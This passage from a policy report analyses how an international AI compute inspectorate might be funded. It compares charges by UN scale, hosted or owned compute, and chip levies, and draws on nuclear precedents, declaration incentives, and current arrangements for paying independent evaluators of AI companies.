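Members could also collect the money from the nuclear industry. In 2006 Shea proposed a surcharge on nuclear electricity, set as a fixed percentage so that it would rise with prices and governments would not have to renegotiate it. He calculated that a surcharge of 1% of generating costs would raise $700 million a year from the United States alone, nearly six times what the IAEA had spent on verification worldwide in 2005. American utilities already paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for nuclear waste disposal,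 so such a charge was practical.

But his estimate looks too high. If $700 million is 1% of the total, American reactors cost $70 billion a year to run. They generated about 780 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour would have cost 9 cents, roughly what American consumers then paid for electricity, including delivery. Fuel, operation and maintenance cost 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a 1% surcharge on them would have raised about $130 million. That figure excludes the cost of building the reactors, but it is still slightly more than the agency's entire verification spending.

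A surcharge based on nuclear electricity output avoids arguments about the probability of war, because output is easy to measure. But output is a poor measure of risk. A country with many ordinary reactors that burn imported fuel would pay far more than one with a single enrichment plant. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has no power reactors, would pay nothing.

Shea thought a surcharge might fit best into a new agreement, such as a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons. If IAEA members revised the agency's Statute instead, they could apply the surcharge only to plants built after a certain date. He also suggested that companies exporting nuclear plants should supply the monitoring equipment as part of the sale. The buyer would then pay for some of the verification in the price of the plant, and engineers could design the equipment into the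 plant from the start. This is close to the OECD's original idea that a product's price should reflect the cost of controlling the harm it may cause.

Governments may want to charge an industry for reasons other than fairness. Members of the International Whaling Commission spent years negotiating rules under which commercial whaling might resume, with international observers on the ships. Broadly, governments opposed to whaling wanted the whaling countries to pay for the observers, while the whaling countries wanted all members to share the cost. The talks broke down in 2006 over this and much larger disagreements. Whaling's opponents had an obvious interest in making it more expensive, so the whaling countries had reason to distrust their arguments about fairness. Nuclear-armed states could be equally suspicious of Burford's proposal, since he openly hopes it would help to devalue nuclear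 weapons.

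## What would each rule charge the states that host most AI compute?

A charge based on risk needs a measure of risk, and for AI the obvious candidate is compute, the processing power of the chips companies use to train and run their models. Compute is much easier to estimate than the chance of a nuclear war. No international inspectorate for AI exists, but estimates of who has the chips are good enough to calculate roughly what states would pay under each rule.

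### What an AI inspectorate would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three things governments might want to verify: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a reported evaluation is authentic.

Inspectors could locate the chips by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their own location, which inspectors could confirm by timing each chip's responses to signals from servers around the world.

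During training, a model learns from data, which takes months for the most capable models. A data centre's operator could keep a log of what its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model to answer users' questions but can't easily be combined with the others to train one.

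Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon. Inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted the model it actually uses. A protected area inside the chip that runs only code both sides have approved might confirm this without revealing the model.

Inspectors could start using visits and cameras at once, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods to need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special hardware in the data centres and a shared data centre that all sides have checked.

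Charging the inspected party would not settle who pays for research or a shared data centre, because neither is part of any single inspection. The number of sites to inspect is also uncertain. If developers can spread a training run over many sites, inspectors may have to check those with only a few thousand chips as well as the largest data centres.

### Who hosts the compute and who owns it

The most recent estimate is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Its web page *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, reports that the data run to June 2026 and that the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024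 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The remaining 18% or so is in relatively few countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for advanced AI development in only 32 countries, with none in more than 150 others.

Epoch AI's estimate covers all AI chips, while an agreement would probably focus on large clusters. Using an older dataset of clusters, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same kind of data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

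Ownership is separate from hosting, since a company can build a data centre in another country. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies just over 5%, at the end of 2025. In a related estimate, Epoch AI puts the five American companies' share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

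| What the estimate counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Large clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by owner | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The American ownership figure is a minimum because it covers only five companies and leaves out others such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI. American companies probably own a larger share of AI compute than is located in the United States, because they often build abroad.

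China's share seems to halve when compute is counted by owner instead of by host country, but much of that drop may come from counting methods. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, so the two shares should be fairly close. The ownership estimate omits chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI puts these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

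Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents at about that time. Epoch AI estimated that Google had a quarter of the total, so Google's 5 million would imply a total of about 20 million. The median estimate of smuggling would therefore add three or four percentage points to China's share, closing most of the gap between 5% and 10%.

### Dividing a budget of $500 million

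Suppose that every UN member joins an AI agreement and the inspectorate spends $500 million a year. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates, based on the budgets of existing bodies, that an organisation enforcing AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. The hypothetical budget is at the top of that range and is more than twice what the IAEA's regular budget provides for nuclear safeguards.

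For 2025–2027, the UN scale charges the United States 22% and China 20.004%, according to the United Nations' *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. Japan's share is 6.930% (The Japan Times, 2024), and Albania's is 0.010%, according to a United Nations document.

Japan is the example of a middle-sized host. We assume it has 2% of the world's AI compute, which is a guess. It seems plausible because *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts the whole European Union below 5% and all countries outside the EU, the United States and China together at about 5%. Albania represents the countries with no frontier compute.

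| Annual bill | UN scale | Shares of hosted compute | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $110.0 million | $360.0 million | $235.0 million |
| China | $100.0 million | $50.0 million | $75.0 million |
| Japan (assumed 2% of compute) | $34.7 million | $10.0 million | $22.3 million |
| Albania (no frontier compute) | $50,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| All other members | $255.3 million | $80.0 million | $167.6 million |

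Charging by hosted compute would more than triple the American bill but halve China's, because China pays a fifth of the UN's budget and hosts only a tenth of the compute. Together, these two largest hosts have 82% of the compute, but they already pay 42% under the UN scale. Their combined bill would rise from $210 million to $410 million, shifting only 40% of the budget to them from the other members.

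Some of the cost also shifts between other countries, so the extra $250 million that the United States pays is the minimum shifted. If all the compute outside the United States and China were in countries that pay almost nothing to the UN, those countries would pay another $90 million. The total shifted is therefore between $250 million and $340 million, or 50% to 68% of the budget. Charging half the budget by each method would shift half as much.

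Rich countries with modest amounts of compute, such as Japan in this example, save a great deal. A small country that hosts many foreign data centres pays much more. If its share was 0.5% on the UN scale but it hosted 3% of the world's compute, its bill would rise from $2.5 million to $15 million. Albania would save only $50,000, which is unlikely to matter much even to a small government.

The UN's peacekeeping budget uses a milder way to charge the largest powers more. It adds a surcharge for the five permanent members of the Security Council, which in 2025 raised the American share to 26.2% and China's to 23.8%. At those rates, the United States would pay about $131 million for the AI inspectorate and China about $119 million. Together they would take on only $40 million of the other members' costs, and China's bill would rise instead of falling.

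The choice of rule would matter even more to China in an agreement between just the two countries. If they split the cost by their UN shares, rescaled to add up to 100%, the United States would pay $262 million and China $238 million. If they split it by hosted compute, the United States would pay $439 million and China $61 million.

Inspected-party-pays would not produce exactly these bills, because the cost of inspecting a site need not rise in proportion to its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. If each cost $1 million a year to inspect, inspected-party-pays would charge China and the United States $1 million each. Dividing the same $2 million by compute would charge China $131,000 and the United States $1.87 million. Inspected-party-pays could therefore charge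 countries with many smaller sites much more than the table suggests.

### Charging the owners' countries instead

If members charged by ownership, the country where a company has its headquarters would pay for the company's chips wherever they were located. The calculation below uses ownership shares of 71% for the United States and 5% for China. It assumes that Japanese companies own 1% of the world's compute, half the share assumed to be located in Japan.

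| Annual bill | Shares of hosted compute | Shares of owned compute | Half UN scale, half owned compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $360.0 million | at least $355.0 million | at least $232.5 million |
| China | $50.0 million | $25.0 million | $62.5 million |
| Japan (assumed 1% by owner) | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $19.8 million |
| Albania | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |

The American bill looks almost the same under either count, but the 71% covers only the five largest American companies. By the shares used here, other owners hold 23% of the world's compute. If American companies own half of that 23%, the American bill is about $413 million, over $50 million more than under the hosting rule. If members added the median estimate of smuggled chips to China's share, its bill would be about $42 million to $44 million.

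Charging by ownership instead of location makes the most difference to countries whose data centres belong mainly to foreigners. If the small country with 3% of hosted compute owned only a tenth of the chips on its territory, it would pay $1.5 million instead of $15 million, less than its $2.5 million share on the UN scale. Many hosts could be in this position, since ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

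Counting chips by owner can still miss who benefits from them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can use many systems remotely through cloud services. A Chinese company could rent American-owned chips in Malaysia, and each of the three countries could then claim that another should pay.

Governments have begun to look at users as well. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes an American export rule of November 2026 that applies to data centres anywhere if they provide significant compute to companies based in China. Estimating use is difficult, however. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those it uses remotely, but gives this figure only to within an order of magnitude. That would be 14% to 16% of a world total of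 17 million to 20 million, and China would pay $70 million to $82 million. The share would be lower if the world total had grown by the time of the estimate.

### Units and dates

The choice of unit, chips or computing power, affects the bill as much as the choice between charging hosts and owners. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of AI chips by number but less than 10% of their computing power, because its chips are on average much weaker. Charging by chip count would cost China $90 million, instead of $50 million if the charge were based on computing power.

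Electricity is another possible unit, and inspectors could probably meter it more easily than computation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at around 11% when measured in gigawatts. That would raise China's bill as an owner from $25 million to $55 million. American chips generally do more computation with the same electricity, so the United States would have reason to prefer charges based on electricity, and China charges based on computing power.

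Compute shares would also go out of date quickly. The UN revises its scale every three years, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that rate, the total stock would grow about sixteenfold in three years. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute, its share of the total would rise from 72% to almost 78%, and a scale based on the earlier share would then undercharge it by about $28 million a year.

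Annual revisions would fix most of this, but they would require new data every year, and customs records contain errors. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Members who relied on Malaysia's records could charge Malaysia for chips that were already in China.

### What existing proposals say about money

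Curl's primer deals with these choices most directly. It recommends tying members' contributions to how much they benefit from the organisation. It cites as precedents the International Maritime Organization, which charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization, which charges them by their share of international trade.

Hosted compute would be a natural equivalent for AI of registered ships, although a government could describe the same charge as payment for a benefit or for a risk. Hosts and owners can also differ widely, as they do in shipping. Panama and Liberia have long been among the maritime organisation's largest contributors because foreign owners register so many ships there.

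Curl adds that such a scale would need a cap on each member's contribution. In the $500 million example, a cap at the UN's 22% would undo most of the change for the two largest hosts. The United States would pay $110 million. Dividing the remainder among the other members by compute would charge China $139 million, so the cap would reduce its payment to $110 million too.

The other hosts, about 30 countries, would have to pay the remaining $280 million. That is almost as much as all members except the United States and China would pay together on the UN scale, but here the countries without compute would pay nothing. Japan would pay $31 million. For each percentage point of the world's compute, the other hosts would pay $15.6 million and the United States $1.5 million. Members could avoid this by setting a higher cap or by charging part of the budget on the UN scale.

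Curl also suggests charging companies for audits. If 45 leading developers paid about $200,000 each, the fees would raise $9 million, which Curl rounds to $10 million. The estimate is rough, is based on what audits cost companies, and assumes that member states pass laws requiring them. The fees would cover 18% of a $50 million budget but less than 2% of a $500 million one, so governments would still pay for nearly all of a large inspectorate. Curl wants the organisation to be able to perform its core functions without voluntary contributions, because its decisions are likely to upset the United States or China.

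The more technical proposals barely cover funding. Neither Scher and Thiergart's report nor the one by Harack and colleagues has a section on who should pay, although the second covers what kind of institution should oversee verification. Belfield's (2024) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency in some detail but has no section on its funding either.

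Belfield's design would nevertheless affect who pays. National regulators would check companies within their own borders, while the international agency would first monitor the regulators and eventually try out its own inspections of data centres. Suppose national regulators spent $400 million of the $500 million, in proportion to the compute in each country, and the agency spent the other $100 million. Even if members funded the agency on the UN scale, the United States would pay $288 million for its own regulators and $22 million to the agency, for a total of $310 million. China would pay a total of $60 million. Both totals are much closer to what the countries would pay if charged by hosted compute than to what they would pay on the UN scale, so members could fund the agency collectively and still leave most of the cost with the hosts.

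## How would states that host AI compute respond to each rule?

No international inspectorate has yet billed anyone for inspecting an AI data centre, so most predictions about how host states would respond are inferred from the chemical and nuclear treaties. The direct evidence about AI is mainly what the American and Chinese governments have said about controls and how AI companies already pay for outside checks.

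### Fees, secrets and the American lead

Inspection fees would be tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter earnings that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres. In the $500 million example, charging by hosted compute would cost the United States $360 million a year. Those four companies spend that much in less than four and a half hours. The government would receive the bill but could pass the cost on to the companies. A small host with 3% of the world's compute would owe $15 million a year, or between $25 and $29 for each H100-equivalent on its territory. A modest tax on the foreign owners of that compute would cover the fee.

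The other costs of an inspection could be much larger than the cost of the inspection itself, which is perhaps $1 million. Suppose a data centre costs $30 billion and is worthless after five years. It loses $6 billion of value a year, so stopping work for a one-day inspection wastes about $16 million. Escorts and preparation might bring the total to $20 million. Suppose also that a leak of the company's model would cost the country $10 billion, and that admitting inspectors raises the yearly chance of a leak by one percentage point. This adds $100 million a year in expected losses.

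If the United States had ten such sites, the burdens of inspection and leaks would cost it $1.2 billion a year before any fee. The fee would add $110 million under the UN scale or $360 million if based on hosted compute. The choice between those rules would change its decision only if the agreement was worth between $1.31 billion and $1.56 billion a year to it. Better inspection methods could save it more than free inspections, which would save at most $360 million a year. If inspectors could check a computation without seeing its contents, and this cut the added chance of a leak to a tenth of a percentage point, the United States would save $900 million a year. A fee based on hosted compute would then be more than half of its remaining cost, so governments might argue more about fees once they had reduced the risk of leaks.

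These figures are invented, but Harack and colleagues also consider secrecy the central political obstacle to some AI agreements, because a state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure. The 1970 nuclear negotiations support the same inference, since states with large nuclear industries worried more about interference in their plants than about money.

Governments' statements about AI itself are consistent with this. In November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that two months earlier he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.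 Curl asks why a country would defer to an international AI agency when it and a few allies can set standards and write export controls themselves. None of these objections is about money, but that is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because no government has yet faced a bill for AI inspections.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspect each other. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new dialogue would meet by November. Both governments' statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

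Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) refers to guardrails in general terms. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a narrower agreement on military AI, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Military AI is an odd place for an inspection regime to start, since Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent even after five years of serious effort.

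The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting, and that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December. None of these accounts mentions inspections, so the two governments have probably not begun to discuss who would pay for them.

### Which data centres would a host declare?

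Fees could have more effect on declarations, at least for small sites. As in the weapons examples, the table compares the cost of declaring a site with the expected penalty for hiding it. It covers four hypothetical sites, with figures in millions of dollars a year. All except the large data centre have about 5,000 chips, worth $30,000 each.

| | Large data centre | Small cluster just above the reporting threshold | Foreign-owned cluster that two states must report | Cluster of smuggled chips |
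|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Burden of hosting | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from exposure | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 |
| Cost of declaring with the fee | 121 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 150.5 |
| Cost of declaring without the fee | 120 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 150.3 |
| Chance of detection | 95% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Penalty | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 155 |
| Expected cost of hiding | 950 | 0.5 | 3 | 15.5 |
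| Choice with the fee | Declare | Hide | Declare | Hide |
| Choice without the fee | Declare | Declare | Declare | Hide |

A very large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph it, so the host gains little by not declaring it. A host that cannot accept the exposure will do better to stay out of the agreement. Scher and Thiergart warn that secret data centres may be hard to find, so a 95% chance of detection may be too high an estimate for a site that a government has disguised. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost of hiding the site falls to $100 million, and the host hides it whether or not there is a fee.

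As with the forgotten dump of shells, the owner of a small cluster has few secrets to lose and is unlikely to get caught, so a $200,000 fee is enough to change the decision about whether to declare it. A private company will often make that decision, since its government can declare only what the company reports. If the government passes the fee on, the company has a reason not to report the cluster, even when the government would rather declare everything.

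If only the host has to report chips held there by a foreign company, it may not know exactly what the company has installed, and the owner's government may assume that someone else is counting. If both governments must report, the inspectorate can compare their figures, as chemical inspectors can compare imports with exports. Here that raises the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, which is enough to outweigh the fee. The comparison needs better records than Malaysia and China keep of their server trade.

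Smuggled chips are different because an owner who declares them might lose them. In that case, declaring them means giving up $150 million, while staying silent carries only a one-in-ten chance of losing that sum plus a $5 million fine. Waiving the fee would not persuade the owner to come forward. Members could offer an amnesty that let owners keep the chips, but the United States is unlikely to want to reward people who broke its export rules.

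### Splitting clusters and moving them abroad

An owner near the reporting threshold also has a legal way to avoid the fee. If the agreement covers clusters of 5,000 chips or more, an owner of 5,200 can move 201 of them to another building. If moving costs $1,000 per chip, it is cheaper than declaring the cluster, even when inspections are free. At $2,500 per chip, the move costs about $500,000, and the owner makes it only because of the fee.

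Splitting could be a significant loophole because developers may be able to divide a large training run between small clusters. Harack and colleagues assume that this would reduce efficiency only slightly. A developer with 100,000 chips at one site might pay $1 million a year for inspections. If it spread them over 20 declared sites at $200,000 each, it would pay $4 million. If it used 21 sites, each would be below the threshold and it would pay nothing. A charge per site therefore penalises an honest developer for spreading out its chips, and gives developers a financial reason to spread them a little further to avoid inspection.

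Charging for each chip above the threshold would remove the sudden jump in the fee. At $25 per chip, the owner of 5,200 chips would pay $5,000 a year, which is hardly worth avoiding. The burden of hosting inspectors would still start all at once at 5,000 chips. Members could make that threshold harder to avoid by counting together all chips that have the same owner or are linked by fast connections, though companies could then use subsidiaries and rented capacity to get around the rule.

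Moving a data centre to a non-member to avoid the fee makes little sense. One idle day at the $30 billion site costs 16 times its annual inspection fee, and a move would take far longer than a day. Moving to escape a limit on training is more plausible, because the right to train a better model could be worth billions. Chip smuggling into China is evidence that some companies will go to great trouble to avoid a restriction, but it is weak evidence of how anyone would respond to a small charge.

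A country could still stay outside the agreement to attract such companies, as some countries attract foreign ships by registering them on easy terms. Restricting trade with non-members, as the chemical treaty does, usually works only once many states have joined, but AI may be an exception. Curl notes that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States dominate the supply of AI hardware, so a small group of founding members could deny chips to states that stayed out. China could resist better than most because it makes some of its own chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that using export controls to concentrate compute would also reduce the number of governments that have to take part for verification to work. But those controls are one of the main disputes between the United States and China, and any agreement would need both countries.

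### A levy on chips when they are sold

Members could collect the money when a manufacturer sells a chip instead of charging for declarations. The levy would already be paid when the owner decides whether to report a cluster, and hiding the cluster, splitting it or moving it abroad would not recover the money. The fee for declaring in the table then falls to zero, so the owner of the small cluster declares it.

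The rate could be very low. If the world had 17 million to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the total doubled every nine months, manufacturers would sell another 26 million to 30 million in 2026. A levy of $16 to $19 on each would raise $500 million. The levy would be less than 0.1% of the price of a $25,000 chip.

A levy would also help inspectors find chips. To check that manufacturers had paid, the inspectorate would need records of how many chips each had sold, and it could also ask for the buyers' names. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. Because the levy would be so small, manufacturers would have little reason to falsify their sales records.

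Buyers in non-member states would also contribute if their suppliers were in member states, so staying out of the treaty would not spare them the charge. Owners of chips already in use would pay nothing, which would please the current leaders and annoy countries that were only starting to build. A company would pay as much for chips it used to forecast the weather as for chips it used to train a dangerous model. Income would depend on sales, but inspectors have to watch all the chips in use. If sales halved in a bad year, income would halve too, even as the number of chips in use continued to grow.

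The levy would not necessarily make the inspectorate independent of its largest members, either. If governments collected it, the United States could withhold what American companies had paid, as it does with its contributions elsewhere. To prevent this, companies would have to pay the inspectorate directly, which governments might resist for the same reason they resist other international taxes. The case for a chip levy is inferred from economic theory and the similar proposal for nuclear electricity. The levy's best feature is probably its effect on declarations.

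### When two rivals pay and inspect each other

In most treaties, the biggest contributors and the most heavily inspected states only partly overlap. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be both major contributors and heavily inspected. Harack and colleagues call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier, and note that some agreements make each state take both roles. If these two states provide most of the money, each can weaken the inspection of its own data centres by not paying.

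The harm from a state withholding payment depends on its share of the budget. If states were charged by the compute they host, the inspectorate would still have $450 million if China stopped paying, but only $140 million if the United States did. China could still refuse to let inspectors in, but it couldn't bankrupt the inspectorate. If the two countries were the only parties and split a $500 million budget in proportion to their UN shares, either could withhold nearly half of it. The OPCW had to plan a pause in its work when it was missing only a quarter of its budget.

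The payment rule also determines which inspections stop. The table covers the case where the inspectorate has used up its reserves and can move money between countries only if the budget is common.

| If the United States stops paying | Inspections in the United States | Inspections in China |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected-party-pays | Stop | Continue |
| Common budget | Shrink | Shrink |
| Each rival pays for inspecting the other | Continue | Stop |

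Charging the inspected party is the most dangerous rule between rivals, because the United States could escape inspection by refusing to pay and still learn about China. A common budget is safer, because the United States would also lose some of its view of China if it withheld money. This protection is only partial if American intelligence agencies can already see most of what China is doing. If each rival pays to inspect the other, a country that withholds money gains only what it saves. The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar arrangement for their missile bases.

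Requiring each side to pay for inspecting the other would be expensive for China. If inspection costs were proportional to compute, China would pay about $439 million of the $500 million total to inspect American data centres, and the United States would pay $61 million to inspect Chinese ones. China would be very unlikely to accept this unless the two sides set equal budgets, which would leave American data centres much less thoroughly inspected than Chinese ones. An equal quota of visits has the same problem. If the United States had 100 sites and China had 30, 18 visits a year to each country would cover 60% of the Chinese sites but 18% of the American ones.

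A better safeguard might be to make access to the findings depend on payment. Curl suggests that an AI organisation could respond to arrears by suspending a member's access to benefits such as scientific reports and model evaluations. If the same rule applied to inspections, a rival that stopped paying would no longer see the inspection reports on the other. Losing that access would probably hurt more than losing a vote, and it could happen within weeks. Requiring each rival to deposit a year's payments in advance would also help.

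Payers can put pressure on an inspectorate without falling into arrears. Curl recalls that some observers thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. An AI inspectorate with two dominant payers might similarly hesitate to report a violation by either. It might also be tempted to match every criticism of one with a criticism of the other, which would be just as bad for its findings. This is also an inference, since no AI inspectorate exists to test it.

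### What should states without compute pay?

If every country joined and each had one vote, those without advanced data centres would have a large majority and could demand many inspections at almost no cost to themselves. If members shared costs on the UN's budget scale, an extra $1 million inspection would cost Albania $100 and the United States $220,000. If they paid in proportion to the compute they host, it would cost Albania nothing and the United States $720,000. Curl notes that CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member one vote whatever it pays, and suggests that an AI organisation might do the same to give developing countries a larger voice. That would be a reasonable way to give them influence, but states that host compute would probably insist on a veto over the budget.

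Poorer members of the IAEA had the same opportunity to demand inspections but mostly asked for technical aid. The equivalent for AI would be access to models and chips. According to The Daily Jagran, China's President Xi has offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Countries without compute may therefore support a larger inspection budget mainly when the hosts offer them something in return, which could make the full cost of inspections higher than the budget shows.

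The argument for charging these countries something is that they also benefit from inspections. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals can harm patients in a country with no AI data centres, so that country gains if inspectors catch a dangerous project early. Its contribution would also make the inspectorate less dependent on the United States and China. If members divided half the budget by hosted compute and half by the UN scale, those two countries would provide 62% of the money instead of 82%. A government that pays also has a stronger claim to see what the inspectors found.

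Countries without compute can object to sharing the cost of inspections because they create very little of the risk and most of the profits go elsewhere. For civilian reactors, the NPT answers this objection by recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy. No comparable treaty gives countries a right to train advanced AI, so a government without data centres can more easily say that it never agreed to the danger and should not have to pay to monitor it. Its citizens may well use the models, though, so it isn't simply a victim.

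Small payments would do little to restrain demand for inspections or raise money. If 150 countries each paid $50,000, they would provide $7.5 million, or 1.5% of the budget, and the charge for an additional inspection would still be too low for them to notice. A cap on inspection days, like the one in the 1971 nuclear agreement, would restrain demand more directly. Members could then decide on grounds of fairness whether Albania should pay $50,000 or nothing, without worrying much about its incentives.

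### Who pays for checks on AI companies now

AI companies' arrangements for outside checks of their models, most of them only a few months old, provide the only direct evidence about payment in this field. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee receive the auditor's reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government will not appoint a common auditor. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not specify who will pay, so presumably each company will choose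 and pay its own auditor.

Anthropic was already doing this. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner and said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, their combined spending would be at least $400 million a year, four-fifths of the budget for the whole inspectorate in the $500 million example. However, the money is for building capacity to evaluate models, so it is not the price of auditing a single company.

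Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. It has said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report could therefore hurt Accenture's own business, even if its evaluation fee were guaranteed.

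On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, to be independent, embedded evaluators should not belong to AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The researchers did not object to every payment from the company under evaluation. This fits the evidence from pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants under the old system chose their auditors as well as paying them.

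METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does not have this financial problem because it is funded by donations. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to many internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but cannot veto the findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has less access and needs the company's approval to publish.

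An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked. But METR could disclose this, which would embarrass Anthropic because it had publicly promised the access. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

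OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators similar access, but press reports of the pledge mention no arrangement for paying them. Reuters later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets, but that Anthropic had since become more flexible.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator |
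|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not specified | Probably each company |
| US government testing | Mainly taxpayers | The government |
| Proposed assessment fund | AI companies, through a pool | The fund |

Government testing removes the company's choice. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models. But public money can be scarce. In 2024, according to Curl, the centre's predecessor had a budget of $10 million, while its British counterpart had about $132 million. A foreign rival would also have little reason to trust a host government's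 tests of its own companies.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for pooled funding. Each AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would select and pay the assessors. An assessor that worked with only one company would have to stop assessing it after a set period, and assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

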